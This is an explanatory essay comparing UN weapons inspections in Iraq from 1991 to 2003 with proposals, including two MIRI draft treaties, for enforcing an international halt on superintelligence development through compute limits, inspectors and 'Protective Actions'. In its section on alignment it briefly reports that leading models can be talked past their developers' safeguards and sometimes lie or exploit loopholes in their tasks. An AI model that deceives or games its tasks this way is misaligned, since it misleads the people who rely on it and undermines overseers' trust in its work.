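# Coercive weapons inspections in Iraq as a model for policing an AI moratorium

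## What coercive inspection is and why it is proposed for AI

Between 1991 and 2003, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for long-range missiles. Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait, and the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq let the inspectors in because refusal meant continued sanctions and, at several points, air strikes. The arrangement broke down in December 1998, when American and British forces bombed the country. A second round of inspections began in November 2002 and ended less than four months later with the American-led invasion.

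Some of the people who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) now cite the Iraq inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has produced two drafts of an international agreement to halt such work. One is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both would send inspectors to verify the halt, and both list Iraq among the precedents for using force against a state that cheats. How good a precedent Iraq is depends on what the inspectors achieved there, and on how far a rack of AI chips resembles a missile or a stock of nerve agent.

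### Inspection by consent and inspection under threat

Most weapons inspections depend on the consent of the inspected government. The government signs a treaty, negotiates the terms of foreign inspectors' visits, and keeps the right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities under similar treaty arrangements.

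In a coercive inspection, a state admits inspectors because others threaten to punish it, by force if necessary, if it refuses. Charles Duelfer, who dealt with Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes for the CIA, describes the Iraqi inspections as "not arms control, but coercive disarmament". He was discussing how a war with Iran might end, in his post *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, which the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money republished in *The 1991 Iraq Model* (2026). Iraq had not volunteered for the inspections. They were governed by a ceasefire resolution, not a peace treaty, so if Iraq failed to cooperate, the other side could resume military action, and sometimes did. The embargo on Iraqi oil would end only when the inspectors reported that Iraq had complied. Monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding its programmes had no end date.

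The distinction between coercive and consensual inspection is not sharp. Iraq formally accepted the ceasefire terms in April 1991, and a state that signs an ordinary arms treaty may also be under pressure from stronger neighbours. Iraq's case differed because the consequences of refusing were more severe.

Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, used the term more narrowly. In her opening chapter of the think tank's *Iraq* (2002), she argued that conditions in the 1990s had heavily favoured Iraqi obstruction. She proposed "comply or else" inspections, in which a multinational force authorised by the Security Council would stand ready to get inspectors into any site at any time. Iraq would have no say over dates or procedures, and its government would be overthrown if it did not comply. In a follow-up report, Cirincione, Mathews and colleagues wrote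 that Resolution 1441, under which inspectors had by then returned to Iraq, contained the core of her proposal. Both the 1990s regime and Mathews's stricter version count as coercive inspection, but hers keeps troops closer to the inspectors.

### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

Three bodies inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991 to 1998. The IAEA Action Team, a unit of the International Atomic Energy Agency, dismantled the nuclear programme alongside it. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 and worked in Iraq with IAEA inspectors from November 2002 to March 2003.

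The dates below come mainly from two Arms Control Association chronologies, *Iraq* and *Disarming Saddam*. The day Iraq expelled American staff comes from the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, and the date of Resolution 1284 comes from a United Nations list of documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait. The Security Council condemns the invasion and imposes an arms embargo and trade sanctions. |
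| 29 November 1990 | Resolution 678 authorises "all necessary means" if Iraq has not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. |
| 17 January to 28 February 1991 | A US-led coalition drives Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. A ceasefire follows. |
| 3 April 1991 | Resolution 687 orders Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range above 150 km. Sanctions stay until it complies. Iraq accepts three days later. |
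| May and June 1991 | Inspections begin. |
| 15 August 1991 | Resolution 707 declares Iraq in "material breach", a violation serious enough to release the other side from its own ceasefire obligations. |
| September 1991 | Iraq confiscates documents that inspectors had seized. A four-day standoff ends after the Council threatens military action. |
| October 1991 | Resolution 715 approves plans for long-term monitoring. Iraq rejects them until November 1993. |
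| July 1992 | Iraq keeps inspectors out of its Ministry of Agriculture for three weeks. |
| January 1993 | Iraq bars UNSCOM aircraft. After coalition air strikes it lifts the ban. |
| February 1994 | The IAEA ships the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium to Russia. |
| September and October 1994 | Iraq threatens to end cooperation and moves troops towards Kuwait. It pulls them back after Resolution 949. |
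| 14 April 1995 | The Council approves limited oil sales to pay for food and medicine. Iraq accepts in November 1996. |
| 1 July 1995 | Iraq admits that it had an offensive biological weapons programme. |
| 8 August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and director of the weapons programmes, defects. Iraq then leads inspectors to a large cache of documents. |
| 1 July 1997 | Richard Butler succeeds Rolf Ekeus as head of UNSCOM. |
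| 13 November 1997 | Iraq expels UNSCOM's American staff, and most other staff withdraw. Russia negotiates their return a week later. |
| 23 February 1998 | UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraq agree special procedures for inspecting presidential sites. |
| 5 August 1998 | Iraq suspends cooperation with inspections. On 31 October it ends monitoring as well. |
| 14 November 1998 | With an attack imminent, Iraq promises to cooperate. |
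| 16 December 1998 | Inspectors leave. Hours later the United States and Britain begin three days of air strikes, Operation Desert Fox. |
| 17 December 1999 | Resolution 1284 replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. |
| 16 September 2002 | Iraq announces that inspectors may return. |
| 8 November 2002 | Resolution 1441 gives Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. |
| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume. |
| 7 December 2002 | Iraq submits a new declaration of its weapons programmes. |
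| 18 March 2003 | Inspectors leave Iraq. |
| 19 March 2003 | The invasion begins. |
| 1 May 2003 | President George W. Bush declares an end to major combat. US forces have found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. |

### What an AI moratorium would forbid

An AI moratorium is an enforced international halt, long or indefinite, to the development of more capable general AI. It would mainly target training runs and leave most existing systems in operation.

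Engineers train a modern AI model rather than programming its abilities line by line. They set up a network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, and a program repeatedly changes those values as it works through data, until the outputs improve. Any computation that adjusts the weights in this way is a training run, whether it builds a model from scratch or modifies an existing one. Inference, which means using a finished model, does not change the weights.

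All of this is arithmetic, and the size of a run is the total number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two drafts use the speed of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, as their unit. Sixteen "H100-equivalents" can be sixteen H100s or any collection of chips with the same total speed.

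A training run of *C* operations on *N* chips takes *t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds, where *r* is the useful speed of each chip in operations per second. Scher and colleagues set *r* at roughly 10^15, which is what an H100 delivers in 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At that speed, a single H100 would have needed about 96 years to train it, and a thousand would have needed about five weeks. Developers of leading models therefore need thousands of closely connected chips working on the same job at once. The times for the two training limits in the drafts are as follows.

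| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

These numbers are the reason for policing AI through hardware. The MIRI drafters would prefer to cap what a model can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they cap computation instead. Chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

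Computation becomes a less useful substitute for ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had once taken about 8 × 10^25. A fixed limit on FLOP would then permit models far more capable than its drafters intended, and inspectors would need to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Both drafts therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This research ban gives inspectors less to count than any other part of a moratorium, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

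### Why its advocates do not rely on alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. MIRI argues for a halt because it believes this work will not be finished in time. Scher and colleagues write that developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly through training, and cannot read its goals from its weights or set them by hand. They point out that users can still talk leading models into producing material their developers try to block, and that models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to prevent it. They expect harder versions of the problem to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

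AI companies propose to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if the companies were far more cautious than they are today. But they object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. In either case, they argue, someone must first be confident that the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy or at least under control.

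None of this proves that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and the paper argues from the risk of catastrophe rather than defending that claim in full. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A reader who thinks the danger is much lower, or who expects alignment to be easy, has little reason to accept a moratorium and even less to accept bombing to enforce one.

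### The two drafts

Both drafts set the same main limits. They ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need supervision, and smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits, because the owner of 16 unsupervised H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

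The upper limit is below the 2025 frontier. It would have made training DeepSeek-V3 illegal, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a low figure to allow for better algorithms. In the annotations to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, they call many of their thresholds guesses that need further study.

The two texts set different rules for runs in the middle band. Under the annotated treaty, a state reports a planned run to a new international agency and may proceed if the agency has not replied within 30 days. Scher and colleagues are stricter and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They also limit the developer to techniques from an approved list. A council of fifteen states governs under the annotated treaty, whereas the United States and China govern by consensus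 under Scher and colleagues' text.

Both drafts are hybrids under Duelfer's distinction. States would join by signing, with the incentive that only members could own or buy AI chips in quantity. But the drafts also authorise "Protective Actions" against members and outsiders alike. This is their term for sabotage, seizure or military attack meant to stop forbidden AI development. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a state that had consented to join would have much less freedom to leave. It would have to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large clusters, and remain open to attack afterwards if it resumed the forbidden work.

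No such agreement exists. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one was missing, and sketched a gradual path that begins with hotlines and voluntary disclosure. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, which Reason described in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill had not become law by early December. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

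### The passage on Iraq

The annotated treaty discusses Iraq in the notes to its article on Protective Actions. The notes list cases in which states acted to stop a technology they considered a threat: UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Three sentences on Iraq follow, which describe UNSCOM as a body set up after the Gulf War to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons. According to the notes, non-compliance "eventually led to Operation Desert Fox in 1998", a bombing campaign to reduce Iraq's capacity to make those weapons.

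The passage stops there, leaving out the war of 2003 and the fact that the inspectors left hours before the first strike and did not return for almost four years. It also presents the episode as a response to "nuclear noncompliance", which describes the 1998 crisis poorly. UNSCOM was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA had made much more progress than UNSCOM and had removed all known weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq by early 1994.

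Scher and colleagues repeat the three sentences in their own notes, changing only a hyphen, but they did revise other precedents. For example, the annotated treaty justifies gathering chips at a few sites by noting that Iran had concentrated its centrifuges at two places, which made them easier to strike in 2025. The later paper drops that example and says only that concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable.

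## Writing the mandate and deciding who commands

UN inspectors drew their powers in Iraq from three resolutions that the Security Council adopted between April and October 1991. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force to restore peace. Its Chapter VII decisions bind every UN member, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

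### The three resolutions of 1991

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the ceasefire terms. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything it had to give up, including laboratories and factories. The Secretary-General had 45 days to propose a special commission, which became UNSCOM, and disarmament was due within 45 days of the Council approving his plan. Iraq would hand over its chemical and biological weapons and destroy its missiles itself under supervision.

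UNSCOM presumed that the whole process might take as little as 90 days, according to Robert Kelley's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer, was a deputy leader of the IAEA Action Team. He says the short timetable made inspectors fear that inspections would end before they had finished, so they destroyed centrifuge parts and whole buildings before anyone had studied them properly. They lost evidence of how far the Iraqi designs had advanced, though inspections continued in some form until 2003.

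UNSCOM and the IAEA had unequal standing. Only UNSCOM could name extra sites for inspection, including the nuclear sites that the IAEA would inspect. The IAEA's Action Team reported to the agency's director general and to the Security Council, outside the agency's normal structure. UNSCOM also insisted on attaching a nuclear expert from New York to every Action Team inspection. Kelley remembers the friction between the two bodies as common but not debilitating.

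Iraq's first declarations left out most of what inspectors soon found. On 15 August, *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's weapons programmes and immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment or records. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that on 6 September Iraq still blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters, and that on 23 September the Council's president issued a statement on Iraq's failure to accept the resolution unconditionally.

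In Resolution 715 of 11 October, the UN Security Council unanimously approved two plans for long-term monitoring, one from the Secretary-General and one from the IAEA. The Council asked for progress reports at least every six months and set no end date for the monitoring.

The table lists the main rights inspectors held by the end of 1991. The entries for the Secretary-General's plan follow the clause-by-clause account that Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, gave before the vote, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991).

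| Right | Basis |
|---|---|
| Inspect any site that UNSCOM named, whether or not Iraq had declared it | Resolution 687 |
| Take custody of forbidden weapons and nuclear material, and remove or destroy them | Resolution 687 |
| Enter any facility and examine any equipment or records, immediately and without conditions | Resolution 707 |
| Choose places to inspect from the air | Resolution 715 |
| Enter and leave Iraq without its approval, with diplomatic immunity | Monitoring plan |
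| Put any question to Iraq and receive a full and prompt answer | Monitoring plan |
| Inspect Iraq's imports and exports, and seize items | Monitoring plan |
| Revise the plan's annexes after informing the Council | Monitoring plan |

Kelley adds that inspectors could interview anyone they chose, and that Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality, equipment or length of stay. He calls the inspection regime one of the most intrusive that victors have ever forced on a defeated state.

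Al-Anbari told the Council that the plan would put Iraq under "permanent trusteeship" and amounted to "a new type of occupation". His specific complaints are harder to dismiss. The plan covered civilian sites and anything that Iraq might use for a forbidden purpose, which could include most of a modern chemical industry. It restricted research on diseases that were neither present in Iraq nor expected there soon. Only the Council could amend the plan, but UNSCOM could rewrite the annexes, which contained most of the detail.

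Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador, answered by listing what Iraq had hidden and obstructed since April. Al-Anbari had complained that Resolution 687 had become a mythical tree sprouting unrelated branches, and Britain's Sir David Hannay replied that branches usually belong to their tree. Hannay was right about the text, which already called for "future ongoing monitoring" and named no end date. But Iraq had accepted that text in April, six months before anyone drafted the annexes, and did not accept the plan until November 1993.

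### Why Iraq agreed

In April 1991 Iraq had little choice. Coalition troops were still on its soil, the embargo had closed its export markets, and the formal ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq notified the UN Security Council that it accepted the terms. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called the terms some of the strictest measures of surrender in military history. Al-Anbari said he would advise his government that the resolution was very bad, but the government accepted it three days later. On 11 April the Council's president confirmed in writing that the ceasefire was in force. The Security Council also recorded that Iraq's acceptance was "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions", and that Iraq's ruling Revolutionary Command Council had made it binding in Iraqi law.

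According to Kelley, Iraq also assumed that the inspectors would soon leave and that it could then return to its forbidden programmes. Al-Anbari's version, given in October, was more flattering to Iraq. He regretted that it had accepted Resolution 687 without a guarantee that the embargo would end. On either account, Iraq agreed to much more than it intended to deliver. Defeat made Iraq accept the terms, but the Council then had to force it to comply site by site.

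### Who could order force

The inspectors had no soldiers, as Al-Anbari pointed out when he objected to a clause that let UNSCOM make its own security arrangements and seize items. He asked whether the commission would come to Iraq on tanks. UNSCOM could report obstruction to the Security Council, and the Council could condemn Iraq, tighten sanctions or authorise an attack. But the aircraft and troops belonged to member states, chiefly the United States and Britain, and the members disagreed about whether those two needed the Council's permission for each attack.

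American and British government lawyers argued that states did not need new authorisation from the Security Council to use force against Iraq. In Resolution 678, in November 1990, the Council had authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce its resolutions and restore peace in the area. The first paragraph of Resolution 687 affirmed that resolution and twelve others, except where the new text expressly changed them, and a later paragraph made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance of the terms. On the lawyers' reading, the Council had suspended the authorisation in 1991 without cancelling it, so a material breach by Iraq would remove the basis for the ceasefire and revive the authorisation. In a narrower version of the argument, the Council had to declare the breach first, as it had done in August 1991, and member states could then decide for themselves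 whether to attack.

Opponents, including the Russian and Chinese governments, replied that the Council had made the ceasefire and only the Council could end it. The last paragraph of Resolution 687 supports them, because in it the Council reserved to itself "such further steps as may be required" to implement the terms. Paragraph 4 also helps them, because it guarantees the border between Iraq and Kuwait and commits the Council to taking "all necessary measures" to protect it, while the paragraphs on disarmament contain nothing similar. Opponents could add that the Council had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait, and that this had been done.

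Neither side's reading fits the whole text. If the 1990 authorisation had lapsed, it is odd that the Council affirmed it in the same document that ended the war. If it had survived for any state to use at will, the Council had no need to reserve further steps for itself. The Council never settled the question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, Resolution 1154 warned Iraq in March 1998 of the "severest consequences" if it broke a new agreement on access to presidential sites. Council members still disagreed about who would decide when to impose those consequences. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December without a new resolution, and the same dispute resumed over Resolution 1441 in 2002.

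### The permanent members divide

The five permanent members all voted for monitoring in October 1991, but six years later they could no longer agree on how to punish obstruction. On 23 October 1997 the Council adopted Resolution 1134, which threatened further sanctions, but China, France and Russia abstained. Three weeks later Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Iraq saw an opportunity in the split.

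According to the United Nations list of resolutions, the Council kept condemning Iraq, in June, October and November 1997 and again in September and November 1998. The strongest penalty was a travel ban, imposed the day before the expulsion. None of these resolutions expressly authorised an attack. France, Russia and China could accept a text that criticised Iraq as long as it did not commit them to force, so a unanimous vote in these years was a poor guide to what would happen if Iraq ignored the resolution.

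After the air strikes of December 1998, Security Council members argued for months over what should replace UNSCOM. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq to finish disarming, while France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*. The compromise passed on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. It created UNMOVIC, which inherited UNSCOM's archives and was to resolve the remaining disarmament questions and run a reinforced monitoring system. UNMOVIC first needed the Council's approval for its organisation and work programme (United Nations, 1999).

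Reuters' *UN Council Adopts Critical Resolution on Iraq* (1999) observed that the abstentions showed Iraq that the Council was divided. Iraq had rejected the resolution before the vote, and no UNMOVIC inspector worked there for almost three years. Resolution 1284 was as legally binding on Iraq as Resolution 687 had been. But in 1991 the Council's demands had the backing of an army and all five permanent members, while in 1999 three of the five abstained.

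### Inspection by invitation in South Africa

While UNSCOM and the Action Team were confronting Iraq, a few IAEA inspectors were checking South Africa's nuclear weapons programme at its government's invitation. South Africa had secretly built seven nuclear explosive devices and had dismantled them by 1991. That year it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. In 1993 it announced that it had built and dismantled the devices, and asked the IAEA to verify this. South Africa had broken no agreement, because it had stayed outside the treaty while the programme ran. The Security Council was not involved.

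South Africa's invitation covered any place connected with the former programme, and other places case by case. Inspectors could not investigate the country's foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or ask about the military systems meant to deliver the weapons. Kelley, who also inspected this programme, considered the limits reasonable and reports that South Africa granted every request for a visit.

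The South African inspections took far less work than those in Iraq. Kelley spent about 30 days in the field investigating the weapons, and his colleagues spent hundreds of person-days reconciling the uranium accounts. He estimates that the Action Team spent about 3,000 person-days in Iraq between 1991 and 1995, not counting a large support staff. In South Africa the inspectors drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. They understood the scope of the programme within six months, although the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

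Consent does not explain all of this. South Africa's programme was smaller than Iraq's, and its government had already decided, during radical changes at home, that it was better off without the weapons, so the inspectors were confirming that decision. They also had less to examine than they wanted, because South Africa had destroyed most of the records along with the devices. A state that privately wanted to keep a weapon could have issued the same invitation and shown inspectors much less.

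Under the settlement, South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, subject to IAEA inspection, and used it to make medical isotopes. Both AI drafts would similarly leave most chips with their owners and monitor what the owners do with them. Iraq was allowed nothing comparable, and Kelley attributes the difference to trust between the governments involved.

### Two councils for an AI halt

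The two MIRI drafts give command to very different bodies. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty gives five of the fifteen council seats to the permanent members of the Security Council and the other ten to states elected by region for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site) needs a majority of eight votes. Eight elected members could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the objections of all five permanent members.

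On paper this removes the weakness that paralysed the Security Council over Iraq, but a powerful state would have other ways to resist. Under the draft, the inspected government must approve the inspectors, usually from lists agreed in advance, a right Iraq did not have. Officials may also be reluctant to use a power that would start a crisis. The IAEA has long been able to demand "special inspections" of suspicious sites, but Kelley counts only two minor uses in some 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. He thinks the agency has lost the right by not using it.

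The annotated treaty also gives its technical staff a power that al-Anbari would have recognised from UNSCOM. If delay would create a security risk, the agency's director-general can immediately change the limits on training runs, the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves them. The deadline is an improvement on UNSCOM, which could revise its annexes without one. An AI treaty would need it more than the Iraq inspections did, because changes to these rules could affect ordinary companies in every member state.

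The drafters let individual states decide whether to use force, which settles in advance the question that divided lawyers over Iraq. Any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden work may take Protective Action, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Except in emergencies, the attacker should first try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but it needs nobody's permission. The drafters base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a weaker legal basis than Resolution 678. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is one. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. States that sign could promise not to retaliate against each other, but that promise would not bind a state that never signed.

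Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with the United States and China and adds other powerful states as needed. They argue that the council can respond faster when fewer parties must agree to a change, and they rely heavily on each of the two governments independently verifying the other's compliance. Since the two decide by consensus, each has a veto, so the council could act quickly against a third country but could never find against either founder. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, the council could do only what both governments agreed to, and a deadlock would leave China to choose between bargaining, withdrawing from the agreement, and sabotage or attack.

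In the notes to its annotated treaty, the same organisation concedes that governments might not trust a central agency to stay independent of its strongest members, and it mentions a bilateral agreement as an alternative. The Iraqi record suggests that the voting rule matters less than either draft implies. China, France and Russia abstained on Resolution 1284 rather than vetoing it, and a majority rule would not have won their support.

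Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a separate difficulty because it is not a UN member. It does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The annotated treaty uses this agreement as a model, in the hope that something similar can be arranged for AI. China would have to tolerate such an arrangement, and could block it under Scher and colleagues' design.

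### Can anyone impose a mandate on the strongest states?

The inspection mandate in Iraq rested on the country's military defeat. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and can veto any Security Council resolution, so nobody is going to dictate ceasefire terms to either. If coercive inspection requires a defeated country, it can't be used on the states that an AI halt most needs to cover.

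Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to consent to a halt rather than be coerced into one. They argue that leaders who understood that superintelligence might kill everyone would want a halt for their own sake, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should persuade them. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The two would therefore have a reason to stop together and then press everyone else to join, offering access to AI infrastructure to those who did and imposing sanctions on those who refused.

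This answers the objection by changing the model. For the United States and China, the regime would resemble South Africa's, resting on each government's own judgement of its interests. Only the remaining countries would be in Iraq's position, or more often in Libya's. Libya gave up a failing nuclear programme in 2003 after watching the invasion of Iraq. No Security Council resolution compelled it to do so, but Kelley describes it as volunteering under huge pressure. Two determined superpowers could probably pressure many smaller states into complying in the same way, particularly those that depend on imported chips.

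The agreement then depends on whether the two governments accept the premise, and its drafters say that neither yet did in mid-2025. The analogy with South Africa also calls for caution, because South Africa could disarm without waiting for a rival, whereas the United States and China would each stop only if convinced that the other had stopped too. That conviction would have to survive changes of leadership for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day compare the risk of a secret foreign project with the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose the second, there would be no victorious army to enforce the agreement.

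### Binding the weak and sparing the strong

A regime built this way also invites the complaint that it restricts only weak states. Al-Anbari made this complaint in 1991, when he said that the ceasefire had left Iraq hostage to "one or two States with veto power". He warned other countries that they could be next. Resolution 687 gives the complaint some support. The Council described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but it ordered no other state in the region to disarm. All five permanent members of the Council had nuclear weapons.

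The AI drafts are fairer in what they forbid. The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP applies to American and Chinese companies as much as to anyone, and those companies would give up the most, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their bombs. But the AI drafts are unequal in enforcement. The strikes on Iran in 2025 showed that an air strike on a data centre in a small country is conceivable, but a strike on one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, and every government would know this when deciding whether to cheat.

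In their notes on withdrawal, the drafters suggest three ways to reduce this immunity without bombing. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the two powers could move key facilities to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. Any of these would give the weaker members, or at least the other superpower, leverage over a strong state, which Iraq's neighbours never needed over Iraq. The annotated treaty's operative text requires none of them, because the drafters chose to keep its deterrents minimal.

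## Getting inspectors through the door

In May 1991 UNSCOM obtained a written right to enter any site in Iraq without notice. Resolution 687 had left the details of inspection open, so UN officials drafted rules and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq rejected the rules as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted them eight days later under heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. For the next seven years Iraq accepted the right in principle but disputed it at particular sites.

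### From New York to the factory gate

UNSCOM's analysts in New York planned each mission. By the mid-1990s they also chose most of the sites for surprise visits, using Iraq's own declarations, defectors' accounts, records from foreign suppliers and photographs from an American U-2 spy plane on loan to UNSCOM. Teams of anywhere from three to more than fifty inspectors met in Bahrain for training, then flew to Habbaniyah air base, about 70 km west of Baghdad. A bus took them into the city, where the chief inspector explained the mission's purpose to Iraqi officials and asked for their cooperation.

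Iraqi escorts, or "minders", accompanied every visit. A team on a surprise inspection took a roundabout route and revealed its destination as late as possible so that the minders couldn't warn the site. On arrival, the inspectors told the staff not to leave, while helicopter crews watched the perimeter for anything leaving the site. The team then searched the buildings, questioned the staff and sometimes took samples back to a laboratory in Baghdad.

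Iraq could interfere at every stage. In 1997 it would not let UNSCOM's transport planes land at Rasheed, an air base much closer to the inspectors' Baghdad headquarters, so every mission began and ended with a long drive. At various times it objected to inspectors' nationalities, closed roads, held teams at the gate and obstructed their helicopters. It could also limit interviews. In June 1997 a team asked to interview 18 Iraqis and met only one, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997). Even after a successful search, Iraq could keep the evidence. From November 1996 to February 1997 it refused to let UNSCOM take pieces of missile engines abroad for analysis.

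Between April and October 1997, visiting teams carried out more than 170 site inspections and resident monitors more than 700, and UNSCOM acknowledged that most went ahead without hindrance. But Iraq selectively refused access to places that UNSCOM particularly wanted to see, so a high rate of successful visits was weak evidence of compliance.

### Seven confrontations

The dates in the table come mainly from a United Nations chronology. The details of military threats come from Jon Alterman's chapter in *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (United States Institute of Peace, 2003).

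| Dispute | Demand and refusal | Pressure on Iraq | Days to agreement | What each side conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment equipment, June 1991 | Inspectors try to stop vehicles carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. Iraqi guards fire warning shots. | The Council deplores Iraq's denial of access and sends a mission to Baghdad. | 12 | Iraq promises immediate access and lets inspectors stop moving vehicles. The UN concedes nothing. |
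| Baghdad car park, September 1991 | Inspectors want to leave with documents on the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq will not let them take the papers off the site. | The Council threatens enforcement. The United States announces that it is sending 96 Patriot missiles and more troops to Saudi Arabia. | 4 | Iraq lets the team leave with the documents. The UN concedes nothing. |
| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | Inspectors want to search for weapons archives. Iraq keeps them out. | The Council declares a "material and unacceptable breach" but does not repeat its earlier threats. | 23 | Inspectors give up their watch on the building after 17 days. Iraq later admits a team. |
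| Flight ban, January 1993 | UNSCOM wants to use its own aircraft. Iraq insists on Iraqi ones. | The Council warns of "serious consequences". American, British and French forces attack. | 11, from the Council's first warning | Iraq lifts the ban. The allies stop the strikes. |
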